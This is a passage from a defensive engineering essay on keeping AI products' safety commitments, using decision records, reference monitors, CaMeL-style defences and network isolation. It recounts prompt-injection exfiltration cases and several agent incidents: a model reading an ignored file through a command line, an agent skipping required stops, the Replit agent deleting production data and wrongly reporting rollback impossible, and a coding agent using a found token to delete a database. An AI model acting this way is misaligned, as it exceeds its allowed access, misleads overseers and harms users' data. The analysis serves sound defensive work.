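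The result is impressive, and it weakens the case for applying the Rule of Two to every agent, which Meta meant only as an interim measure. But a low attack success rate is not enough to support a commitment. If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would still be compatible with a true rate of about 0.4%, and a customer relying on a promise that attacks cannot succeed has no way to plan for that.

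### Small exceptions that undid a limit

Anthropic launched Claude's web-fetching tool in September 2025 with a good rule, which software outside the model enforced. Like ChatGPT's download tool, Claude's tool refused any address that the model had constructed. It could fetch only addresses that the user had provided or that came from "previous web search or web fetch results", according to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation.

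The last few words contained an exception that let Claude follow links written by a fetched page's owner, and its choice of link could reveal something about the user. A researcher, Ayush Paul, used this to obtain a user's name, home city and employer from the ordinary Claude chat product. Claude never broke the rule as written, because it had not constructed any address.

The exception was easy to miss. Willison (2025) quoted the full list when he wrote about the launch, but he worried about a different entry, addresses in user messages, because developers often paste text from strangers there. After trying the consumer app, he concluded that nobody could use the tool to extract data. Willison (2026) reported that Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and that it had since removed the exception.

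The graph test alone would not have caught this, because every request passed through the address check. Deleting a gate from the graph reveals the paths that avoid it, but someone still has to examine what the gate lets through. Anthropic's rule described how addresses could be constructed, but users cared about whether their details stayed private. A commitment that states this outcome gives a tester a reason to try the permitted links as well.

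Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had a different kind of exception, which let it send emails to the user's own inbox without approval. Microsoft's *Application card* calls user approval the product's "primary safety mechanism" and lists sending emails among the actions that require it. The exception probably seemed harmless, since nobody else would receive the message, but the leak that Willison reported in May 2026 relied on it.

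The graph test would have worked here if someone had drawn the mail program as a node with an arrow to the outside world. The path runs from the agent to the message, then to the mail program, which requests the message's images from an outside website. No step on this path goes through the approval dialog. The user who opens the message is on the path but doesn't know there is anything to approve.

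Microsoft's description of the gate is still hard to test. According to its August 2026 help page, Cowork requires approval for "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages", which arguably leaves out a message to oneself. For a scheduled task, Cowork may collect the approvals during setup so that later runs need none. Microsoft's preview documentation also described a "Don't ask again" option that skips the prompt for similar actions in the same conversation. Each of these may be a reasonable convenience, but together they mean a customer can't tell from the words "requires approval" whether a person will see a particular email before it goes out.

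Exceptions can also become dangerous over time. Salesforce restricted which websites its AI agent's interface could load images from, but the list of trusted sites still included a domain whose registration had expired. In 2025, security researchers registered the domain and showed that the agent could send customer data to it.

Sometimes a team creates an unintended exception by restricting one tool and overlooking another that does the same job. The file-reading tools in Google's programming product Antigravity refused to open files on a project's ignore list. In a demonstration that Willison described in November 2025, the model was refused such a file and turned to a command-line tool to read it.

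*Metis* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions as they run, concludes that a gate must report which paths to an effect it covers. The building assistant's vendor can meet that requirement by attaching a short list to its rule. The operator's approval covers settings typed into the control system or applied with the button, but not tickets. Until someone repairs the ticket path, the vendor can't truthfully tell customers that a person approves every change.

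## Recording the decision and the reasons for it

The vendor now has a testable rule, but no record of why it exists. Suppose the engineer who wrote it leaves. A year later, a colleague notices that the assistant has no password for the heating controllers, and she can't tell whether someone withheld it to protect tenants or never got round to adding it. According to Michael Nygard's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), she can either blindly accept the decision, even though the reasons for it may no longer apply, or blindly change it and risk doing damage without realising.

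Nygard's remedy was the architecture decision record (ADR), a text file of one or two pages that states a single decision. Developers keep it in the same place as the code. He wanted short files because, in his view, teams never keep large documents up to date and nobody reads them. Each record has five parts:

- **Title:** a number and a short noun phrase
- **Status:** proposed, accepted, deprecated or superseded
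- **Context:** the technical, political and social pressures on the decision, in neutral language
- **Decision:** what the team will do, in full sentences that begin "We will"
- **Consequences:** everything that follows from the decision, including the drawbacks

If the team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record, marks it as superseded and links to the replacement. Martin Fowler's *Architecture Decision Record* (2026) sets a stricter rule that a team should never reopen or change a record it has accepted, only supersede it. The team then has a log of which decisions governed the work and for how long. Safety commitments need this log because a customer or an accident investigator may need to know which limit applied on a particular day.

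Later templates add more fields. A popular one is MADR (Markdown Architectural Decision Record), which dates from 2017. In *The Markdown ADR (MADR) Template Explained and Distilled* (ZIO, 2022), its co-creator Olaf Zimmermann describes fields for who made the decision, whom they consulted, and the advantages and drawbacks of each option. An optional "Confirmation" section explains how the team will check that the product matches the decision. The project's page, *Markdown Any Decision Records*, suggests a review or an automated test of the code's structure. MADR's date field gives the day of the last update, which fits badly with Fowler's rule, so a team that follows his rule should enter the date of acceptance instead.

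*One Size Fits All?* (Nogueira, Silva and Conte, 2026) compared the two templates in an experiment with 33 software engineering students. Each student documented one decision with Nygard's template and another with MADR, a week apart. Nygard's template had a median score of about 0.8 out of 1, against 0.7 for MADR. But the score was based mainly on how quickly students worked, how little they needed the instructions, and what they thought of the template. The only test of comprehension was whether they could identify the main fields. The experiment is therefore good evidence that Nygard's template is easier to fill in, but it doesn't show which template is more useful a year later to a reader unfamiliar with the decision. Some students thought MADR explained the reasons for a decision better.

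### What a safety commitment adds

The short form is probably enough for most decisions. A safety commitment needs seven more pieces of information, which can still fit on two pages.

The first thing to record is the hazard, the harm that the limit prevents. An engineer who knows that "no write access" exists to keep tenants from freezing will see why recalibrating a sensor matters as much as changing a setting.

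The record should also list the assumptions behind the limit, especially facts about customers' systems that the vendor can't see in its own code. It should name the mechanism that enforces the limit and the tests that show the mechanism works. Such tests are usually optional in ordinary templates, such as the *Architecture decision record template* from NHS Wales (GIG Cymru). The *ADR template* from Cosmos, a blockchain project, requires test cases for decisions that affect consensus, the process by which the network's computers agree. A vendor could likewise require tests for its safety commitments but not for other decisions.

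The remaining three fields are an owner, the events that force a review, and the people who may supersede the record. The owner should be a job title, because people leave. The events have to be observable, such as a colleague proposing a new tool, because nobody can say on which day "circumstances changed". *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) adapts decision records for work with coding agents and also requires an observable review trigger in each. If the record doesn't name who may supersede it, the team building the next feature will probably supersede it themselves, in good faith and under a deadline.

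### The records for releases 1 and 2

The vendor's record for the first release could read as follows.

> **ADR 7: No write credential for heating**
>
> **Status:** Accepted 2 February 2026. Superseded by ADR 12 on 1 June 2026.
>
> **Context:** The assistant suggests heating settings for 40 buildings. Its model reads sensor labels that contractors can edit, so we expect it to sometimes follow instructions planted in them. Typing in settings takes operators time, but buildings warm slowly, so a short delay does little harm.
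>
> **Hazard:** A wrong setting exposes occupants to dangerous cold or heat, or freezes the pipes, before anyone notices.
>
> **Decision:** (The five-part rule goes here in full: no language model may change a connected building's heating without an operator's approval.) We will keep this rule by giving the product no credential that can write to a heating system. Operators will type in each setting.
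>
> **Assumptions:** (1) No other software acts on the assistant's output. (2) Operators read a suggestion before they type it in.
>
> **Mechanism:** A read-only account in each customer's control system.
>
> **Tests:** Before each release, we will use the product's account to try to change a setting, a schedule and a sensor calibration in a test building. Every attempt must fail. We will also check that each customer's account is still read-only and repeat the graph test.
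>
> **Owner:** Head of controls engineering.
>
> **Review when:** Someone proposes a tool that can change data in another system, a customer connects other software to the assistant's output, or someone proposes running the assistant without an operator.
>
> **May supersede:** The head of engineering and the safety lead together, after telling customers.
>
> **Consequences:** Operators spend time typing and will sometimes mistype. The assistant can still mislead them. Customers can check the limit themselves by looking at the account's permissions.

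Release 2 adds the one-click button. The program behind it needs a password that lets it change the heating, so the product contains a write credential for the first time.

> **ADR 12: Heating changes through an apply service**
>
> **Status:** Accepted 1 June 2026. Supersedes ADR 7.
>
> **Context:** Operators have asked us to end the retyping, which takes hours each week and introduces errors.
>
> **Hazard:** The hazard in ADR 7 still applies. Anyone who steals the new credential could also change the heating in every connected building.
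>
> **Decision:** We will keep the rule in ADR 7 word for word but change how we enforce it. Until now, we had no write credential. One program, the apply service, will now hold one and will write a setting only after an operator clicks to approve it.
>
> **Assumptions:** (1) No other software acts on the assistant's output. (2) Operators read a suggestion before they click. (3) Only the apply service can read the credential. (4) The model has no tool that could click the button.
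>
> **Mechanism:** The service runs separately from the model. It accepts one building and one setting per click, exactly as the screen showed them. The credential can change temperature settings but not schedules or calibration.
>
> **Tests:** We will send the service requests with no approval, with an old approval, and with an approval for a different building or temperature. We will also try to read the credential from the model's environment. Every attempt must fail. We will then repeat the graph test.
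>
> **Owner:** Head of controls engineering.
>
> **Review when:** Any event in ADR 7 occurs, another program needs the credential, someone proposes approving several changes with one click, or operators accept every suggestion for a month.
>
> **May supersede:** As in ADR 7.
>
> **Consequences:** Operators save time. Customers can no longer confirm the limit by checking for a read-only account, and we will tell them so before release. A fault in the apply service could now change the heating without approval.

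The rule is the same in both records, but the guarantee in the second is weaker. In release 1 the product could not change the heating. In release 2 it can, and the tenants' safety depends on a program working correctly. A vendor that had recorded only the rule would have had no reason to write ADR 12 and might have added the new credential as an implementation detail.

At release 3, the ticketing plugin triggers a review because it can change data in another system. The reviewer then has to check the first assumption with each customer, and would find the maintenance software.

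### When to write a safety case

A decision record covers one decision, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a whole system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms in Britain write safety cases. The writer starts with a claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims until there is evidence for each.

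For the building assistant, the main claim might be that the product does not expose occupants to dangerous temperatures. Three smaller claims could support it: the model cannot change the heating without approval, operators notice dangerous suggestions, and the heating controllers refuse extreme settings if both of these protections fail. The tests in ADR 12 are evidence for the first claim. To test the second, the vendor could slip bad suggestions into a trial and count how many the operators approve. To check the third, an engineer would have to inspect the controllers.

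The reasoning in both records depends on operators reading the suggestions, but neither record contains a test of whether they do.

A safety case takes far more work than a two-page record, and the vendor has to revisit the argument whenever the system changes. That work is hard to justify for an office building whose controllers already refuse extreme settings. It is worthwhile when a failure could injure people, when safety depends on several protections working together, or when an outsider such as a regulator has to judge the product without relying on the vendor's word. A vendor that wanted to sell the assistant to hospitals should write a safety case, with its decision records as part of the evidence.

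### Who keeps decision records

In *Using Architecture Decision Records in Open Source Projects*, Buchgeher, Schöberl and colleagues (2023) searched public projects on GitHub for decision records and found only 921 repositories with at least one. About half of these had between one and five records, which Buchgeher and colleagues take as a sign that many teams tried the idea without fully adopting it, though some may have had few big decisions to record. The number of projects using records rose every year. Where teams used them more systematically, at least two people contributed over a longer period.

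*Architecture Decision Records* (Santana Junior, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) examines 5,800 records from 921 repositories. About 63% were already marked "accepted" or an equivalent when they were created, so nobody could use the records to object before the decision was made, though teams may have discussed it elsewhere. The study also found mostly small correlations between record-keeping and measures of project quality, such as the time taken to resolve issues. These correlations are weak evidence that records improve software in general. They reveal little about whether records protect safety commitments, because none of the measures tracks whether a limit held.

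According to Nogueira and colleagues, an industrial study led by Bardha Ahmeti found that introducing decision records improved team satisfaction and made teams less dependent on individual memory. But *Exploring the Adoption and Effectiveness of Architecture Decision Records* (2023), by Ahmeti, Linder and Wohlrab, reports that practitioners worried about how much to document, where to put it and how to keep it up to date.

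Research offers little ready-made help with linking decisions to code. *Traceability of Architectural Design Decisions and Software Artifacts* (Hyun and Hurtado, 2023) reviews the proposed methods and finds that developers rarely document decisions explicitly. Most of the methods try to recover decisions from other documents, and there is no standard for where to link them. The vendor can start with something simpler, such as writing "ADR 12" beside the credential's permissions and in the name of each test. An engineer about to widen those permissions will then see that a record exists.

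### Do records go unread?

The main objection to keeping such records is that people write them and then forget them. *Lore* (2026), a proposal for preserving the reasons behind code, argues that records in separate files routinely become outdated. It recommends putting the reasons in commit messages, the notes that developers attach to each change, because a message stays with its change. That is a good way to explain a change, but the decision in ADR 7 was to leave something out, which may involve no change to attach a message to.

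Even rules that an agent loads every day can be false. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined 184 checkable rules about which parts of a program may depend on which others, taken from the instruction files that coding agents load at the start of each session. They confirmed that the code broke 33 of these rules (18%) on the day developers wrote them, and nearly all stayed broken. In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending code was older than the project's first instruction file, so the developers had apparently described the architecture they wanted rather than the one they had. The vendor can avoid this mistake by running a record's tests before marking it accepted.

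Records do work when a build or a review depends on them. Ghimire and Damian cite earlier research in which an automated check ran whenever developers integrated their changes, and the developers fixed the violations it found before each release. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) turns written rules into programs that block forbidden commands and report forbidden code. On 300 programming tasks, coding agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints when these programs were running, compared with 67.0% when they only had the rules in their prompt. Even 88.3% is far too low for a safety commitment, so a failed test has to stop the release.

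Someone other than the agent under test should decide whether it has failed. In Abdo and Brom's workflow, a coding agent ran 247 checks for undeclared file changes and judged the results itself. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 checks. The protocol required it to stop work each time, but it stopped in only four. Most of the changes came from Abdo and Brom's own requests or from the computing environment, so continuing may often have been harmless, but the agent had no authority to make exceptions.

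A language model could also compare records with the code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations*, Su, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tried this with four small models on records from 109 projects. The best model was right in 91% of the 305 cases that people checked. Decisions about infrastructure and deployment caused the most errors. Newer models would probably make fewer errors.

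However, a better model would not remove the main difficulty for ADR 7. Su and colleagues gave the models the five most relevant pieces of code and told them to count a decision as violated if they found no trace of it, but a missing credential leaves no trace. The account's permissions are also in the customer's control system, where a model reading the vendor's code can't see them. For these reasons, the test in ADR 7 tries to change the heating.

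*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that design documents, decision records and dedicated reviews protect an architecture better than inspecting every code change. But a decision record protects the architecture only if someone has to read it. The vendor's release script can run the tests for every accepted record and, if a test fails, block the release and print the number of its record. An engineer who wants to ship then has to read the record and either fix the product or ask the head of engineering and the safety lead to supersede the record.

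## Enforcing the limit outside the model

A test that blocks a release catches a broken limit only after an engineer has built something that breaks it. How easily an engineer can break the limit depends on where the vendor enforces it. ADR 7 relied on the customer's control system, which gave the product a read-only account. The vendor could instead have written "never change the heating" in the system prompt, which takes a minute, but the contractor's sensor label might override that instruction.

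### The reference monitor

Security engineers have had a standard for judging such mechanisms since 1972. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of specialists how to keep a malicious user from reading everyone else's files. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

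- **Always invoked:** no access goes around it.
- **Tamper-proof:** the programs it controls can't alter it.
- **Small enough to verify:** people can analyse and test it completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial system of the time, a Honeywell computer, failed these requirements. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program that needed to read or write a file had to call the operating system, which mostly ran with that check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Anderson argued that the operating system could not itself serve as the monitor, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

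An AI agent with a restricted calendar tool and an unrestricted command line has the same flaw as the Honeywell machine. A language model that judges another model's actions fails Anderson's third requirement, because nobody can test it completely. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) apply Anderson's requirements to recent defences in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. They argue that every credible defence that limits an agent's actions is a reference monitor placed where the agent calls its tools.

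The apply service in release 2 could meet all three requirements if its code stays short. It stops meeting the first requirement once anything else in the product can change the heating.

### Seven places to put a limit

The table ranks seven places to enforce a limit, from easiest to hardest to undo. A tool wrapper is code that gives the model access to only some of another system's functions. A policy engine checks each tool call against written rules.

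| Layer | What undoes it | What it stops | Main cost | Request that loosens it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt instruction | Text that misleads the model, or a plain mistake | Many errors and crude attacks | Almost none | "Stop it refusing so often" |
| Client setting | A user's click | Accidental use of a feature | Missing features or extra prompts | "Remember my choice" |
| Tool wrapper | A code change, or a second tool that does the same job | Operations the wrapper leaves out | Development work for each operation | "Let it run code" |
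| Policy engine | An edit to a rule | Calls with forbidden values or sources | Writing rules, and legitimate tasks blocked | "Make an exception for this customer" |
| Separate credential | New permissions from the other system's owner | Anything the account may not do, whichever program tries | More accounts to manage | "Let it fix the faults it finds" |
| Network isolation | A new route or firewall rule | Contact with any system off the permitted list | No live data or downloads | "Let it look things up" |
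| One-way hardware link | New equipment on site | All traffic in one direction | Special equipment and software | "Let us manage it remotely" |

The order is approximate. In a badly run cloud account, one administrator can change a firewall rule as quickly as a prompt. The harder limits are also less precise. A policy engine can reject a setting of 30 degrees and accept 21, whereas a one-way link blocks both. A product will therefore usually need several layers, with the commitment enforced by one that the product team can't change alone.

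### An instruction at Replit

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit's tool, which builds software from plain-language requests. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing, but the agent deleted data from the production database behind his live application. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also wrongly reported that a rollback would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data himself.

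Only the instruction protected the data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, Replit used the same database for previews, testing and production. Lemkin described the project as a demo app, so the harm was smaller than some headlines implied, but the project held real data and he estimated that he lost around 100 hours of work.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". That is a good commitment, but nothing in Replit's architecture had enforced it until then. Over the following weekend, the company began automatically separating development databases from production ones. It also improved its rollback system and started work on a planning-only mode that lets users discuss changes without risking live code. NDTV reports that Masad promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem.

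Keeping the agent out of the production database matters most, because the live data then stays intact even if the agent ignores a code freeze. A planning-only mode helps only if people remember to turn it on.

### Wrappers and policy engines

A tool wrapper for the building assistant might offer only one function, which sets a room to between 16 and 23 degrees. The model then can't request 30 degrees or recalibrate a sensor. But the wrapper limits only the requests that go through it, so the range no longer applies if release 4 lets the model write a program that can reach the control system directly.

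A policy engine sits in front of all the tools, so a new tool doesn't automatically escape it. Progent, a research system, checks each call against rules about which tools an agent may use and with what inputs. Narisetty and colleagues report that in its developers' tests, Progent cut the success rate of prompt injections from 39.9% to 1.0%. In their own test on a small open model, the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. They then wrote an attack specifically for Progent, and it succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is encouraging, but they tried only one hand-written template on one weak model.

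Progent's weakness is that a language model writes its rules. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, tested it on long tasks with 27 to 39 tools available. With three commercial models, agents completed 52% to 60% of the tasks without a defence and 7% to 25% with Progent. The rules became less accurate as the number of tools grew, and by the later steps they blocked almost everything useful. People should write the rules for safety commitments. The building assistant needs only a few rules, and an engineer can read them all in a minute.

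### How CaMeL separates plans from data

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It fixes an agent's possible steps before any model reads untrusted text. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's parts as two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step.

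1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails, web pages or other outside data. It writes a short Python program to carry out the request.
2. The interpreter runs the program and keeps a label on every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. Anything computed from that value inherits the label.
3. When a step involves understanding untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
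4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy and refuses calls that the policy forbids.

Suppose an operator asks the building assistant to summarise the coldest rooms and email the summary to the caretaker. The privileged model writes a program that reads the sensors, has the quarantined model write the summary, and sends the email. The contractor's label can distort the summary, but it can't add a step that changes the heating, because the program was already complete when the quarantined model read the label.

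If the operator asks the assistant to apply whatever setting the sensor report recommends, the program contains a heating step from the start, and the label can supply the number. Fixing the steps in advance doesn't prevent this, so the vendor also needs a policy, for example that no value derived from a label may reach the heating without an operator's approval.

### What CaMeL costs

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 tasks in office work, messaging, banking and travel. Narisetty and colleagues report that in its original evaluation CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and that no attack of the kind it was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL also used almost three times as much text, which model providers charge for.

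Later tests found a much greater loss of usefulness, mainly on tasks whose steps are hard to predict. Li and colleagues note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan along the way. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, such as a purchase where the agent learns at checkout that it must log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models they report in detail. No attacks succeeded either, but that means little when no tasks were completed. This is close to a worst case, since every task was of the kind CaMeL handles badly. The result is a strong reason not to use CaMeL for open-ended errands, but it is weak evidence about how CaMeL would handle routine heating reports.

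The policies also reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the completed runs but finished only 37.5% of the tasks, about half as many as with the checks off. Without the checks, some attacks succeeded. In one task, the user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a loop that could run any tool the file named, which gave the file's author the control that CaMeL is supposed to withhold.

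Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a program changes it because of a secret, but not when the program skips a change for that reason, so an attacker can learn something from the unmarked value. They built an alternative with machine-checked proofs that its labelling has no such gaps. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks on, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures came from a task in which the user told the agent to pay whatever a file requested, after the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

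Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are a harder case because the planner can't see the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write fallbacks for every screen it expected. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five on AgentDojo, and the agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still push the agent onto the wrong branch of a valid plan. In one demonstration, the agent clicked an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice and was taken to a malicious site.

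CaMeL seems to interfere less with task completion as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on multi-step industrial tasks, with CaMeL running in each of several cooperating agents. It reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

In their separate security test, though, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. A team using that model may still have reason to use CaMeL, because the test used a fixed set of attacks. Narisetty and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers designed new attacks against twelve defences, most of which had reportedly stopped almost every attack, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time. Anderson argued similarly in 1972 that when a team hired to break into a computer system fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system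 is secure.

#### When one agent becomes several

A product team may split one agent into several to make it easier to maintain. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this can cancel CaMeL's guarantee even if every agent runs CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. A second agent read the applicant database, which contained a planted instruction, and the coordinator put the resulting summary into its request to a third agent. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it planned an extra step and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

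The repair is to send instructions and data between agents in separate fields and have an interpreter refuse any instruction containing text from a tool. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the repair. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the guarantee from running CaMeL in each agent fails in any such hierarchy where at least one tool returns untrusted data. The vendor would therefore need to treat splitting an agent into several as a change to the commitment's mechanism, even though users would notice no new feature.

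### Credentials at Railway and Amazon

A credential limits what an agent can do in another system regardless of which tool or program makes the request. It works as a limit only if its owner knows what it permits.

A coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software to car-rental businesses, on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page. The agent was Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6, and its task involved only the staging environment, a copy used for testing. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume through Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

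PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote in a post quoted by The Daily WTF that his company had created the token to add and remove web domains. He said Railway gave "no warning" that the token could also delete production data. Railway's version, which Abdelwahab gives in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, differs mainly in emphasis. He writes that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest kind available, and that narrower ones existed. But he concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

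Railway already had a safeguard that would have helped. Its dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that users could undo them, but its programming interface deleted volumes immediately. The delay failed Anderson's first requirement because it was only in the dashboard, which the agent never used.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* confirms that Railway restored the data, after early messages suggested that it couldn't. Railway then applied the 48-hour delay to its API and also delayed the deletion of backups. It said it would reconsider how it presents the different kinds of token.

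Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for chosen projects and offers a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". The server is an improvement, but that claim holds only for an agent with no other way to access Railway, and the PocketOS agent had a command line and a file containing a token.

The facts of the Amazon case are more disputed. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, fix a problem without supervision. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the report as saying that this caused a 13-hour outage and that Amazon's AI tools had operator-level permissions with no mandatory review by a second person. The Stack quotes a senior employee who told the newspaper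 that there had been two such outages, "small but entirely foreseeable".

In a rebuttal, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", and said the December 2025 event affected one service, a cost-tracking tool, in one of 39 regions. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon's denial was narrower, saying the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". An outsider can't tell from these statements whether there was a second incident inside the company.

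But both sides say that someone had too much access. Amazon correctly argues that the same misconfigured role could have caused an outage with any developer tool or by hand. That is also a good reason to give an agent a narrower role than its operator's, because an engineer's role includes permissions for many jobs besides the agent's. Amazon says it has since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access.

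Even a narrow role can gain permissions over time. In its guidance on agent permissions, Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because the job looks read-only. When the team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, the team grants more access than the job needs instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends separate roles for reading and writing, and temporary permissions that expire automatically. For the building assistant, this would mean keeping the read-only account from release 1 and giving the apply service its own account, so that expanding one account's permissions doesn't change the other's.

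### Network isolation and Lockdown Mode

A program that the model writes in release 4 could search the product's files for a credential, as the PocketOS agent did. The vendor can prevent this by running these programs on a machine that contains no credentials and has no network route to the apply service or to any building. The programs can still analyse temperature data that the product copies to that machine. But customers will soon ask for features such as live weather forecasts, and the vendor will have to allow a new network connection for each one.

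OpenAI's Lockdown Mode closes openings of this kind in ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it in February 2026, at first only for organisations. It mainly targets the last step of a data theft, when ChatGPT sends information out, and so removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that browsing uses only stored copies of web pages, so that no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI turns off any feature for which it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety".

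According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the mode turns off deep research and agent mode. ChatGPT can't download files for analysis or fetch images from the web, and users can't grant network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. In personal accounts, Lockdown Mode also blocks live access to outside services and write actions in apps when these conflict with its protections.

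Several things stay open:

- Codex keeps whatever network access it had.
- In workspaces that an organisation manages, apps don't turn off automatically. Administrators choose which apps and actions remain, and OpenAI advises against write actions whose effects an attacker might see.
- Planted instructions can still arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and make an answer wrong.
- Memory, file uploads and conversation sharing work as before.

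OpenAI says the mode does not guarantee that no data will leak. Enabled apps and unforeseen combinations of features could still let data out.

The mode is optional because it removes much of what people use ChatGPT for. OpenAI aimed it at a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and wrote that most users don't need it. That is defensible for a general product, since someone planning a holiday would lose live prices to guard against an attack that may never come. But it means a company can't assume the mode is on for its staff.

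The mode's strength also depends on who can turn it off. On a personal account, the user can disable it for one chat from a label beside the text box. The restrictions are as strong as network isolation while they are on, but a client setting is enough to undo them. In a managed workspace, the Lockdown Mode role overrides any other role that would grant a blocked feature, and only a workspace owner can remove someone from it. An organisation that wants to make a commitment about ChatGPT should use the managed version.

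### One-way links and nuclear plants

A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. The US standards institute NIST includes it in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), and NIST's *unidirectional gateway* entry describes hardware that is "physically unable to send any information at all back". According to LMU's *OT Security Notes* (2026), the usual design is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and a receiver at the other. The receiving end has no transmitter, and there is no second fibre for a reply.

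For the first release of the building assistant, the vendor could put the transmitter on the building's network and the receiver on the assistant's. Temperatures would flow out, but no action by the model, an attacker or a careless engineer on the assistant's side could send a setting back through the link. The operator would enter settings at a workstation inside the building's network.

The diode meets Anderson's last two requirements better than any software. Reprogramming can't add the missing transmitter, and an inspector can see that it's missing. The first requirement still takes work because the diode controls only its own cable. Someone has to find any other connections, such as a modem that connects the heating controllers to the manufacturer's technicians.

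A diode has considerable drawbacks. Computers normally confirm that they have received data, but they can't do this across a diode. OPSWAT, which sells diodes, says that customers have to plan for adapted protocols, buffering, checks that the data arrived intact, and changes to how people work. The assistant couldn't request a fresh reading from a sensor. The need for remote access most often rules out a diode, and Fortiphyd's *Data diode* entry notes that diodes are not always practical where people need it. The one-click button in release 2 would be impossible without new equipment in all 40 buildings. A diode also wouldn't help keep a commitment about privacy, because it lets data out.

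Nuclear plants apply the same idea to the systems that shut down a reactor. US regulations require designers to separate these protection systems from the ordinary control systems, so that the protection still works if any one control component fails. The plant's other computers may display readings from the protection system, but designers must limit the connections between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's cybersecurity guidance describes a layered network in which data flows only outward from the most protected level, which contains the safety systems. The separation protects against both faults and attacks, and it extends to power supplies and wiring.

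This is the strictest form of "no write access", and few AI products need it everywhere. The building assistant's vendor can use it for one part of the system. When release 2 lets the product change the heating, the vendor can require each building to keep a frost thermostat and a high-temperature cut-out that work without the network and that only a technician on site can adjust. An error in the model or the apply service could then make the rooms uncomfortable, but it couldn't switch off the devices that keep the pipes from freezing.

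## Reviewing each new feature before release

The read-only account, the apply service and the frost thermostat all depend on facts about the rest of the product that a new feature can change, so the vendor has to check every feature before release. But it may ship dozens of changes a month, most of them unrelated to the heating, and a full safety study of each would waste a lot of effort.

Before making a change, older industries do a change impact analysis to find out which safety claims and tests the change would invalidate. Industrial software, nuclear power and medical devices differ mainly in how they decide which changes need this analysis and in who may approve the result.

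### Going back to the earliest affected stage

IEC 61508 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for safety systems built from electronics and software, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. It sets out a lifecycle from hazard analysis through requirements, design, coding and testing to operation and modification. The 1997 text of the software part (IEC, 1997) arranged the development stages in a V, which pairs each design stage with a testing stage, so an engineer who changes the design also has to reconsider the matching test.

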